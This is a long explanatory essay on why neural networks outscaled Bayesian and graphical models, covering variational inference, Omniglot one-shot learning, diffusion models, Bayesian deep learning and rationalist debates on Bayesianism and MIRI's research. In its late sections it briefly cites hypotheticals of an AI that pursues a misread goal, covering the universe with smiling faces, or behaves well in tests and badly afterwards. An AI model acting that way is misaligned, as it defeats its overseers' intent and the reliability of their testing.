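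where x is the data. This quantity never exceeds log P(x), and it reaches that limit only when q is the exact posterior. In the wet-grass example, the joint probability of wet grass is 0.188 with rain and 0.32 without. Setting q to a 50% chance of rain gives −0.712. Setting it to 37% gives −0.677, which is the natural logarithm of 0.508 and the highest value possible.

The engine can estimate the slope of this quantity from a small batch of data, so variational inference works on data sets far too large for Stan's sampler. A Pyro program can also contain neural networks, or train one to output approximate posteriors directly (amortised inference). But if the family is too simple, the approximate posterior can be much too narrow. If two unknowns have a bell-curve posterior with a correlation of 0.9, and q treats them as independent, the best q gives each only 19% of its true variance.

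Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at MIT presented Gen in 2019. Gen lets users program the inference as well as the model. To find an object in an image, for example, a user can have a neural network propose likely positions and then refine them by Metropolis-Hastings. Gen calculates the acceptance probabilities, which are easy to get wrong when worked out by hand. Gen is designed on the assumption that, for hard problems, someone still has to choose a method that suits the model, which is much of what the sceptic on LessWrong had said in 2010.

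### Learning a character from one example

The strongest evidence that probabilistic programs could do something neural networks could not came from research on handwritten characters. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Science, December 2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested whether a program could learn a new written character from a single example, as people can. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by twenty people.

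Their method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it:

1. Choose the number of pen strokes, and the number of simple movements in each.
2. Choose the movements from a library, with each one depending on the one before.
3. Choose where each stroke begins: independently, or at the start, at the end or along the length of an earlier stroke.
4. To draw a particular example, add some unsteadiness of the hand, shift or stretch the whole character, and put ink on the page.

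The first three steps define the type of character, ψ, and the fourth produces an individual drawing, θ, and its image, I. For M images of one character,

P(ψ, θ₁, ..., θ_M, I₁, ..., I_M) = P(ψ) × product over m of P(θₘ | ψ) × P(Iₘ | θₘ)

BPL learned its library and probabilities from images and pen-stroke recordings of characters in 30 alphabets. To read a new character, it searches for the few drawing programs that best explain the image. It then checks how well each program, with small adjustments, can reproduce another image.

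In the main test, people and machines were given one new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for BPL, 13.5% for a convolutional network, and 8.0% for another convolutional network optimised for the task. BPL's performance depended on the structure of its model, since its error rate rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues removed its ability to build characters from several strokes.

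BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges compared examples drawn by nine people with examples drawn by BPL and tried to identify the machine's. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and 59% of the time when they could watch the drawings take shape. But copying is a narrow kind of creativity. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) notes that the people who drew the Omniglot characters had instructions to reproduce them as accurately as possible.

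These results support explicit models more than they support general engines. Lake and colleagues wrote a special search for this one problem, with fast methods to suggest strokes and further steps to refine them. They also supplied the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. (Researchers have since had language models write probabilistic programs, which could reduce this kind of work.)

### What neural networks later achieved

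Many researchers took up Omniglot, but often with an easier task. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, complained that most new systems had to distinguish characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. Researchers also quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating each one. One well-known method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% under these conditions but 13.7% on the original task.

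Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept the idea of a drawing program but used neural networks to determine where each stroke starts, what path it takes and when the character is complete. This model needed less design by hand and had an error rate of 5.7%. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, used a network that compares two images through attention and estimates whether they show the same character, without a drawing program.

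The table gives error rates on the original type of task. The last column is for networks that also trained on rotated or distorted copies of the characters.

| System | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network, 2019 | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
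| ARC, an attention network, 2017 | – | – | 2.25% |
| Feinman and Lake, 2020 | 5.7% | – | – |
| Polis and Ilin, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% | 1.75% |

On the 400-question test, Polis and Ilin's network made 10 mistakes and BPL made 13, a difference too small to rank them. The human figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Polis and Ilin also reported a perfect score, but only when their program could assume that the 20 test images in each round all showed different characters, which let it work by elimination.

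The column for five alphabets is the better test of learning from little experience, since few people know more than a handful of alphabets. BPL's error rate barely rose there, while the best network had an error rate of 21%. Adding rotated characters to the training data reduced this to 4.9%, close to BPL's rate. Artificial data could therefore make up for most of what the network lacked, and it is much easier to produce than a theory of handwriting. By 2022, Sun, Tu and Guyon's *OmniPrint* described recent methods as almost perfect on Omniglot and offered a harder replacement.

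BPL kept its advantage in versatility for longer, because a single model could classify characters, break them into strokes and invent new ones. In 2019, Lake and colleagues found that no new system had attempted all five of their tasks. Feinman and Lake's model handled four of them, but it was still partly a probabilistic program.

Neural networks have since improved at drawing as well. Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) tested diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. In *Latent Representation Matters*, they judged that the gap between people and machines in drawing from one example was "almost closed". Their main test used sketches of everyday objects, and the models trained on 275,000 drawings (500 in each of 550 categories). BPL had learned from about 19,000 (20 of each of 964 characters).

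## Why neural networks scaled and graphical models did not

A neural network can learn from a million photographs because each training step takes relatively little computation. For many graphical models, each step requires solving an inference problem, and inference is computationally hard in general. People also had to choose a graphical model's variables and links, while neural networks learned their own features. The arithmetic of neural networks also happened to suit graphics processors.

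### The partition function

An undirected graphical model, such as the restricted Boltzmann machine, gives each state x an energy E(x) that depends on the model's weights. Low energy means high probability:

P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−E(x)) over all states

Z is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training makes the data more probable, so the program needs to know how log P(x) changes with each weight. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, derive this slope. Since log P(x) = −E(x) − log Z, it has two parts, and the slope of log Z is

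(1/Z) × Σ e^(−E(x)) × (−slope of E(x)) = −Σ P(x) × slope of E(x)

The result is

slope of log P(x) = −(slope of E at x) + (average slope of E under the model)

The first term needs only the training example. The second is an average over every state the model can be in.

The smallest example has two on-off units and one weight w. The energy is −w if both units are on and 0 otherwise, so Z = 3 + e^w. Averaged over the data, the slope is the share of examples in which both units are on, minus the model's probability for that state. Suppose both are on in half the examples. At w = 0, the model's probability is 1/4, so the slope is 0.25 and w should increase. Training ends when e^w / (3 + e^w) = 0.5, at w ≈ 1.1.

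Here Z has four terms. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, Z has 2^784 terms, or about 10^236, and its value changes whenever a weight changes. A program can estimate the average by Markov chain Monte Carlo, but it needs new samples after every update, and each sample may take a long run of the chain. Contrastive divergence starts the chain at a training example and stops after a few steps. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) notes that this method began with restricted Boltzmann machines, where it is the reconstruction procedure described earlier. Song and Kingma warn that stopping early biases the slopes, so the trained model may not match the data.

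Bayesian networks have no such Z, because each probability table already adds up to 1. Latent variables cause a similar problem, however. If z stands for the latent variables, P(x) is the sum of P(x, z) over all z, and

slope of log P(x) = Σ P(z | x) × slope of log P(x, z)

Because P(z | x) is the posterior, the program has to do inference for every example at every step. With 100 true-or-false latent variables, the sum over their possible values has about 10^30 terms unless the graph allows a shortcut.

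Some graphical models avoid both problems. If the data include every variable of a Bayesian network, a program can learn its probability tables by counting. In a hidden Markov model, message passing gives the exact posterior quickly. Builders had to choose between models simple enough for exact inference and richer ones they could train only approximately.

### What a neural network's gradient costs

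A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications to compute. Backpropagation needs another million to carry the slopes back to the inputs, and a million more to find the slope for each weight. Computing the full gradient therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass, however many such layers the network has. The gradient for a given example is also exact and requires no sampling.

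Neural networks that output probabilities also need a normalising sum, but a short one. AlexNet's had 1,000 terms, one for each category. A language model that generates each piece of text from 50,000 options needs one sum of 50,000 terms per piece. A text of 1,000 pieces therefore takes 1,000 such sums, although there are 50,000^1,000 possible texts of that length.

A language model that predicts text one piece at a time is formally a Bayesian network in which every piece has all the earlier pieces as parents. Pearl's networks reduce the number of parameters by leaving out links, while a language model keeps every link and reduces the number by replacing the conditional probability tables with a neural network that uses the same weights at every position.

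### Who chooses the variables

The alarm network has five variables because a person named five things that mattered. A photograph is a grid of pixels, so someone who wants a variable for "ear" has to define it and specify how ears produce pixels. Programs can search for the links between named variables, but the number of ways to connect them with arrows without making a cycle grows from 29,281 for five variables to about 4 × 10^18 for ten.

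A builder can also add latent variables whose meaning is learned in training, as in a deep belief network, but training then requires inferring their posterior. People who built graphical models of images therefore had to supply the knowledge themselves or do the extra computation to learn it. Backpropagation trains a neural network's hidden units to reduce the error without computing a posterior.

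People still make design choices about neural networks. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, compares choosing a network's architecture to fixing the links of a graphical model, because the architecture limits the functions that training can find, much as the links limit the distributions that the model can represent. But the choices for a network can be much less specific to the task. Convolution, for instance, is as useful for recognising cars as for recognising dogs.

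### Graphics processors

A graphics processor does the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, because running a batch of examples through a layer means multiplying two full tables of numbers. Graphical models often have irregular links, so the processor has to fetch scattered numbers from memory. Programs for these models also have to store very small probabilities as logarithms, which makes adding them slower.

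*Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) addresses this problem for probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products of simpler distributions. With the right restrictions on its links, a circuit gives exact probabilities in a single pass, so it has no intractable partition function. Every hidden Markov model can be written as such a circuit.

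In a circuit with about 150 million links, the layers of sums took over 50 times as long as the layers of products, though they should have needed only 5.6 times as many memory reads, because the processor kept reloading the same numbers. Liu and colleagues grouped the links into blocks, which reduced the reloading and turned much of the work into matrix multiplication. On one graphics card, a pass through 60,000 training samples for a hidden Markov model with 8 million links took 111 seconds with one existing program, 4.6 seconds with another, and 0.6 seconds with their new program, PyJuice.

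Although hidden Markov models were decades old by then, better software could still make their training about eight times faster. Graphical models were therefore at a disadvantage partly because of their existing software.

### The variational lower bound

Deep learning also took over part of the older method. The quantity that Pyro maximises, the variational lower bound, can train a neural network to do inference for a latent-variable model. For any value of z, the product rule gives

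log P(x) = log P(x, z) − log P(z | x)

Take any distribution q(z), add and subtract log q(z), and average over q. The left side does not depend on z, so

log P(x) = average of [log P(x, z) − log q(z)] + average of [log q(z) − log P(z | x)]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the posterior. It cannot be negative. Since log t is never more than t − 1, the average of log [P(z | x) / q(z)] is at most the average of P(z | x) / q(z), minus 1. The average of the ratio is the sum of P(z | x) over the values of z that q covers, which is at most 1. The average log is therefore at most 0, and the divergence, which is its negative, is at least 0. This makes the first average a lower bound on log P(x). In the wet-grass example, setting q to 50% gave a divergence of 0.035, which is how far the bound fell below log P(x).

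Finding the best q separately for each of a million images would be slow. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained one network, the encoder, to output q for any image. This is called amortised inference because the computation done once, during training, is spread over all later uses. A second network, the decoder, gives the probability of the image for each z. Together the two networks form a variational autoencoder.

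Suppose z has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and x is z plus bell-curve noise of variance 1. The posterior for z has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. A sampler would have to estimate this posterior again for each x, but an encoder can learn to output x/2 as the mean. At x = 2, an encoder that ignores x and outputs the prior gets a lower bound on log P(x) of −3.42, while one that outputs the correct posterior gets −2.27, which equals log P(x).

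To train the encoder, the program needs the slope of the bound through a random choice of z. Kingma and Welling let the encoder output a mean μ and a spread σ, drew a random number ε from a standard bell curve, and computed

z = μ + σε

Now z changes with μ at a rate of 1 and with σ at a rate of ε, so backpropagation works as usual. One draw per example was enough with batches of about 100 examples. Training did not require running a Markov chain for each image.

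The variational autoencoder is still a directed graphical model, with an arrow from z to x, but it gives up much of what Pearl valued. Nobody names the latent variables, and an encoder that can output only one bell curve cannot represent a posterior with two separate peaks.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model applies the bound to a chain. The first link is an image x₀, and the latent variables x₁ to x_T are increasingly noisy copies of it:

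log P(x₀) ≥ average under q of [log P(x₀, ..., x_T) − log q(x₁, ..., x_T | x₀)]

Here q is a fixed rule for adding noise, so there is no encoder to train, and the network learns only the reverse steps, which remove noise. The bound is a sum of roughly one term per step. With bell-curve noise, each term becomes the squared error in the network's guess of the noise, multiplied by a constant. Developers often change these constants to get better images, so they optimise a quantity related to the bound but not identical to it.

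If each step multiplies the pixel values by √0.99 and adds noise of variance 0.01, the image after t steps is

x_t = √(0.99^t) × x₀ + √(1 − 0.99^t) × ε

After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of each original pixel value is left. Because the formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, each training update only requires picking a step, adding the noise and running backpropagation once. Generating an image is slower because the program removes noise many times in a row.

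The same training rule can also be derived by avoiding the partition function, Z. Z is the same for every image, so it drops out of the slope of log P(x) with respect to the pixels. Song and Kingma explain that a network can learn this slope from noisy data. If the noise is σε, the target is −ε/σ, so predicting the noise and learning the slope differ only in scale. A program can then generate samples by following the slope with added randomness. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes this as noisy descent on the energy and connects it to the reverse steps of a diffusion model.

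### Computing power against human knowledge

Sutton (2019) argues more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but eventually limits a program's improvement as computing gets cheaper. In chess and Go, for instance, programs that relied on large-scale search beat those built on human understanding of the games.

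Sutton's lesson isn't an argument against probabilistic models as such. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, hidden Markov models, which are a kind of graphical model, were the general method, and they beat programs that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later beat hidden Markov models by using even less human knowledge and more computing.

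It also does not explain why extra computing power helped neural networks more than graphical models. Markov chain Monte Carlo is also a general method that can use any amount of computation. A better explanation is that each training step took less computation for a neural network, so the same computer could make many more useful updates.

### Fitting functions or building models

Darwiche, a graphical-models researcher, distinguishes between building a model of the world to reason with and fitting a function that maps inputs to outputs. In his view, deep learning revealed more about the tasks than about neural networks. Recognising objects and speech turned out to need only function fitting, which became practical once people had enough data, fast enough computers and better statistical techniques.

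He gives the example of a balloon that raises a lever as someone blows air into it. A function fitted to past records can predict the lever's position from the amount of air, but it cannot predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) similarly distinguishes fast, opaque learners from slow, transparent solvers, and thinks robust AI needs both.

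Darwiche also thought standards had dropped. Early researchers judged translation programs by how far they fell short of perfection, while someone reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist. Lower standards may explain why translation became commercially useful, but not why neural networks beat probability models, since both faced the same tests. He also asked whether deep learning could pass a science test for middle-school pupils. Language models later did, so function fitting could do more than his 2017 examples showed.

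### Luck, software and money

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to AlexNet and graphics processors, and warns that chips designed for transformers could now hold back other kinds of model. The survey *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) adds that easy-to-use software greatly increased the use of deep learning in industry, while Bayesian software did not support deep models well.

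Darwiche also says that researchers are "bullied by success" into pursuing whatever currently works. A young vision researcher told him that a paper without deep learning could no longer get into a top conference. Darwiche had seen the same thing in the late 1980s, when probability displaced logic and departments almost stopped teaching logic to AI students.

These effects help explain why the gap kept growing, but they explain less convincingly how it began. Deep learning did not start with more prestige, since in 2010 Dechter and colleagues could still write that Pearl had made probability "the prevailing language of modern AI". More data does not explain the early speech results either, because the deep network of 2011 beat a Gaussian mixture system trained on the same recordings.

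### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train graphical models and neural networks of many sizes on the same data, with equal computing budgets and equally good software. If the errors of both kept falling at the same rate, hardware and software would probably account for most of the historical gap. If the graphical models stopped improving while the networks kept improving, the cause would more likely be the models themselves. PyJuice makes this comparison more practical, and Liu and colleagues have used it to train much larger circuits than before.

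Researchers can isolate the effect of difficult inference by keeping a latent-variable model and changing only how they train it. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models come close to this test. Both are latent-variable models that became practical for large image collections once an encoder, in the first case, or a fixed noise rule, in the second, replaced the search for each image's posterior. This is good evidence that inference was a major obstacle, although these models also benefited from learned features and graphics processors.

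Testing Darwiche's distinction requires cases like the pinched balloon, where conditions change in ways the training data do not cover. If networks fitted only to past inputs and outputs did as well in such cases as systems with an explicit causal model, the distinction would matter less than he thought.

### Bayesian methods in large networks

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, although many settings may fit the data about equally well. By Jaynes's standard, the network should take all of them into account. Bayesian deep learning does this approximately by drawing S settings from their posterior and averaging the predictions:

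P(y | x, data) ≈ (1/S) × Σ P(y | x, weightsₛ)

Suppose three settings of a model's parameters fit a hospital's records equally well, but give a new patient different chances of having a disease: 99%, 60% and 30%. A program that uses only the first setting reports 99%. The average of the three is 63%, which better reflects how much uncertainty remains given the records.

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that large AI systems need such methods. Their co-authors include Yee Whye Teh and Max Welling, who had helped to develop deep belief networks and variational autoencoders. In their opening example, two chat assistants misidentify the formula for sulfuric acid as osmium tetroxide, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. They expect Bayesian methods to reduce this kind of overconfidence and to help where data are scarce. (A chatbot's stated confidence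 is itself generated text, so a posterior over the weights would not correct it automatically.)

They name scalability as the main obstacle, and each of the standard methods has a drawback:

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | Fits a bell curve around one trained network | Cheap, but misses other good settings |
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks from different starting weights | Multiplies the cost of training and use |
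| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Samples settings from the posterior | More flexible, but slower than ordinary training |

Choosing a prior is also difficult. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2024 thesis, credits Cox and Jaynes, among others, with codifying the rules for learning optimally from data. But it points out that people cannot interpret a network's individual weights, so they cannot express what they know as a prior over those weights.

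Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, claim that sampling has become practical. If each Markov chain starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way, sampling takes about as long as that training did, compared with 10 or 100 times as long with older methods. They collect results from several teams, including Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), whose *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* introduced a software library for such methods. Duffield's team sampled part of the language model Llama 3.

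| Model | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, images | 22 million | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Llama 3, text | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, text | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

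The image-model experiments compare sampling with deep ensembles, a strong baseline, so even small gains are respectable. Sampling also improved the predicted probabilities in both cases. But the largest network in the collection whose weights were all sampled had 73 million weights, not many more than AlexNet had in 2012. Sampling under 3% of Llama 3's weights made the model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but slightly worse at English.

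Using a sampled network also takes a lot of computation, because each setting of the weights has to make its own prediction. Sommer and Rügamer say it can take up to 1,000 times as much as using an ordinary network, even when many processors share the work. They propose condensing the samples into a smaller set, or sampling only a small group of added weights and leaving the rest fixed. They answer the objection that nobody could store many copies of a model the size of GPT-5 by saying that any company able to train one could afford the storage.

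The company would also have to run all those copies, which is harder than storing them. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that if measuring uncertainty takes much more computing than ordinary prediction, it may be wiser to use that computing to improve the predictions. Sommer and Rügamer admit that the benefits for open-ended writing are unclear, because a text can continue in many acceptable ways even when there is little uncertainty about the model's weights. They see a stronger case where a language model has to choose among fixed answers, as in medical triage.

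## How the rationalists revised their expectations

Some rationalists questioned their preference for Bayesian methods before neural networks gave them much reason to. In *Bayesian Flame*, an early LessWrong post, a convert to Bayesian statistics admitted that, until two days earlier, they had believed in it without understanding it. The convert added that most other converts had only a vague idea of what the rival school, frequentism, did. Frequentism treats a probability as a long-run frequency and judges a method by how often it goes wrong, whatever the truth turns out to be.

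In August 2012, one blogger who was normally "a hard-core Bayesian" predicted that AI techniques that try to approximate probability theory would tend to work best. AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge weeks later. The blogger already had one doubt, that a Bayesian program can only choose among the hypotheses its builder gives it, and no builder can list them all.

### Guarantees without a trusted prior

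Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, made the fullest case against the preference in *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012), where he complained that people let their philosophy of probability decide which algorithms they used. He accepted the theorems in favour of Bayes, including de Finetti's betting argument and the complete class theorem, which shows that for any non-Bayesian way of making decisions there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well in every case. But these theorems don't account for computation, and the best method that a computer can run in reasonable time may not be Bayesian.

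The two schools also aim at different things. If θ is the unknown state of the world and U(θ, a) is the value of action a in that state, a Bayesian chooses a to maximise

Σ P(θ) × U(θ, a)

and a frequentist, in Steinhardt's account, chooses a to maximise

the minimum over θ of U(θ, a)

which needs no prior. Suppose one of 100 boxes has a trap in it. Opening that box loses £1, opening any other wins £1, and leaving them all alone wins nothing. A Bayesian who thinks all boxes equally likely to have the trap opens one and expects to gain 98p. The worst-case rule says to leave them alone, because any box might be the wrong one.

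Steinhardt left random choices out of the example to keep it simple, but allowing them makes a large difference. Someone who picks a box at random expects 98p wherever the trap is, so the worst-case rule then agrees with the Bayesian. This holds only if whoever set the trap cannot predict the choice.

Steinhardt's other example is rock-paper-scissors, in which a Bayesian player models the opponent and makes the move with the best expected score. An opponent who has a copy of the player's program can run it to predict each move and win every time. A method called multiplicative weights avoids this problem. In 2014 Steinhardt wrote a second, much more partisan essay centred on methods of this type. It describes a gambler who knows nothing about horses but can see how n other people bet before each race.

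In a simple version, every adviser starts with a weight of 1. Before each race the gambler picks an adviser at random, in proportion to the weights, and copies the bet. Afterwards the gambler multiplies the weight of every adviser who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small number such as 0.1. If a share p of the total weight was on advisers who were wrong, the gambler had a probability p of being wrong too, and the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηp, which is at most e^(−ηp). Write L for the gambler's expected number of mistakes over all the races and B for the number the best adviser makes. The best adviser's weight ends at (1 − η)^B, and the total cannot be smaller than that, so

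(1 − η)^B ≤ n × e^(−ηL)

Taking logarithms gives, for η = 0.1,

L ≤ 1.054 × B + 10 × ln n

With a billion advisers, the last term is 207. If the best adviser is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 races, the gambler expects at most 2,314 mistakes. Over longer runs, a smaller η narrows the gap further. Steinhardt calculated that with a billion advisers and at most $1 at stake per race, 2,800 races are enough for the gambler to come within ten cents a race of the best adviser.

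This argument doesn't assume that the races follow a pattern or are independent of each other. It also applies to rock-paper-scissors, with "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" as the advisers. In every round one of them wins, one draws and one loses, so their scores add up to zero, and the best of the three can't end below zero. So at worst, the player almost breaks even against an opponent who knows the program but not the random numbers.

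An early commenter on the 2012 essay called that last condition unfair because it lets the adversary read everything except the random numbers. Steinhardt answered that people can keep random numbers secret, but guaranteeing that an opponent can't predict something else is much harder.

The method still uses some Bayesian ideas. Its equal starting weights act as a prior, and someone has to choose the advisers. Steinhardt also pointed out that if the penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the corresponding method is ordinary Bayesian updating. The method's advantage is a guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best adviser, even if every adviser has a false picture of horse racing. Its forecasts may still be poor if the best adviser's are.

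### Yudkowsky's reply

The 2014 essay also contained a challenge. There are a million unknown numbers, all but 100 of them are zero, and a statistician has 10,000 measurements, each a known weighted sum of the million. There are about 10^442 ways to choose which 100 are not zero, so no program can consider each possibility. Steinhardt knew people who had solved such problems with approximate Bayesian inference, and he respected them because it was hard. A standard frequentist method solves it easily by minimising

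Σ(measurement − prediction)² + λ × Σ|uᵢ|

where the uᵢ are the unknown numbers. A penalty on absolute size sets most of them to exactly zero, whereas the squared penalty described earlier only makes them smaller.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism was meant to be a background theory, not a toolbox. When a frequentist algorithm worked, there was supposed to be a Bayesian explanation of why. In his view, the penalty method was just an efficient way to find a good point on a landscape that probability theory defines. He wrote that a theory of knowledge fails only if it gives wrong answers "even in the limit of unbounded computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge".

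Steinhardt's 2012 essay gives an example that fits this view. Kneser-Ney smoothing is a trick for estimating the probabilities of rare word sequences, and researchers later found that it closely resembles approximate inference in an advanced Bayesian model. The trick came first, probably because it was much easier to find. Steinhardt made the same complaint about the complete class theorem, which guarantees that some Bayesian rule is at least as good as yours but doesn't identify it. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, by a statistician who had kept faith in "the Bayesian dream" through three years of a Stanford doctorate, adds that the research literature has no convincing example of anyone putting even a tiny part of their beliefs into a prior.

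This reply kept probability theory as the standard for good reasoning but gave up the prediction that AI would be built with explicitly probabilistic methods. If any method that works counts as Bayesian underneath, probability theory gives a builder no reason to prefer Bayesian networks to neural ones, and no engineering result can count against the theory. Yudkowsky made the same distinction about neural networks in that discussion. He wrote that they had been useful for many problems, but that this "doesn't make them good epistemology", and that they were no guide to how to think about an AI's thinking.

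He was more worried about guarantees that rest on past behaviour. He asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became powerful enough to cover the universe with tiny smiling faces. His own rough idea was an AI that is uncertain about its goal and asks its programmers when the goal is ambiguous. Steinhardt sketched nearly the same idea, an online learner that can always ask the programmers, losing only a little value each time, say 0.001 units. Steinhardt also thought the Bayesian version gave the disaster a low prior probability and so drew attention away from it.

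A reader of the 2012 essay asked whether safe AI needs worst-case guarantees and therefore frequentist methods. Another replied that if θ ranges over all possible worlds, everybody dies in at least one of them whatever anyone does. Every action then has the same worst case, so worst-case reasoning provides no basis for choosing between them. Steinhardt agreed, and thought that an AI would most likely need Bayesian ideas somewhere.

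### Logical induction and MIRI's agendas

MIRI kept working on the theory of ideal reasoners while deep learning spread. One of the main problems it studied was a gap in Jaynes's account unrelated to priors. Jaynes's robot is consistent, so if A implies B, it can't give B a lower probability than A. Axioms imply their theorems, so a robot that is certain of the axioms must be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. It must therefore assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that the trillion-trillionth digit of π is a 7. For a reasoner that can't compute the digit, 10% is a reasonable estimate, but it is an error under Jaynes's rules.

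In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction, which allows such answers. It works like a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays £1 if the statement is true. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The traders are computer programs, and they include every trading strategy that runs reasonably fast. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

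Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5p for digits it has not yet had time to compute. A trader who buys one share in each of 1,000 digits pays £50. About 100 of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader collects about £100, and can repeat this forever. The requirement rules out such endless profit, so the price must approach 10p, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits that predicts them better. Other traders enforce the rules of probability by exploiting inconsistent prices, as in de Finetti's betting argument.

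To find the prices, the algorithm admits more traders each day, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond smoothly to small changes in price. In the long run the prices settle and obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor only approaches the consistency that Jaynes demanded from the start, but a bounded reasoner can do no better. However, the algorithm is much too slow to use, and its guarantees don't specify how long the prices take to settle.

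A logical inductor also resembles Steinhardt's gambler, since it gets its results from competition among many advisers. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue from 2023, a defender of Bayesianism as an ideal says that logical induction looks more frequentist than Bayesian for this reason. The method does not require its advisers to be rational by any prior theory. Both participants think Bayesian machine learning has failed in practice. The defender does not think this vindicates frequentism, arguing that builders need a theory of what goes on inside an AI as well as good results, because it might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The critic concedes that frequentist theory had not predicted the success of deep networks either.

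MIRI responded to deep learning in 2016 by announcing a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on how to make very capable systems safe if people build them with methods much like those of the time. One topic was how a system could notice that its training examples fit more than one rule, as with the tanks and the clouds, and ask its users which one they meant. Others were how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, and how to make a system complete a task without large side effects.

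The agenda was meant to make learned systems safe, whereas Yudkowsky had earlier treated them as something to avoid. But MIRI soon spent little time on it. MIRI's November newsletter (2017) listed mostly research on decision theory, including a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on a new theory of rational choice, and a comparison of logical inductors that decide by P(Y | do(X)) with others that decide by P(Y | X).

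### Yudkowsky on deep learning after 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a LessWrong discussion of the match, one commenter thought Yudkowsky had probably been "wrong to bet against" neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. One reply was that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage, because it had to choose a design that people could make predictably safe, while its competitors could choose whatever was most capable. Someone else said that AI should use whatever works, which another commenter called a bizarre position for anyone who wants to know that an AI is safe.

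In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match, Yudkowsky (2016) attributed DeepMind's lead to a "big architectural insight", though he did not mention neural networks by name. He described the insight as a general method of learning that had already mastered dozens of Atari games and let the company ignore most of the work of earlier Go programmers. He took this as support for his side of the debate with Hanson, who had expected AI to advance through many companies trading specialised parts.

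The match supports him on that point, but it fits less well with his older argument about understanding. DeepMind's insight was about how to make a program learn. Nobody there had first worked out what good Go consists of, though the parable of the calculators implies they would have needed to.

Yudkowsky's view of the Bayesian standard had not changed. At around this time he told the science journalist Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that no process produces an accurate map of the world without "Bayesian structure buried somewhere inside it". He guessed that the brain was not literally a Bayesian engine, any more than a Honda is a Carnot engine, and that much of it would look ad hoc. He still did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms from neuroscience.

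In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky responded to the next version of AlphaGo, which used no human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. This time he said plainly that the program was "built entirely out of neural nets". He again counted the result in his favour against Hanson, writing that accumulated human skill had turned out to be as poor as he had claimed. Hanson replied that one capable program built around one simple tool reveals little about how complex a broadly intelligent system has to be.

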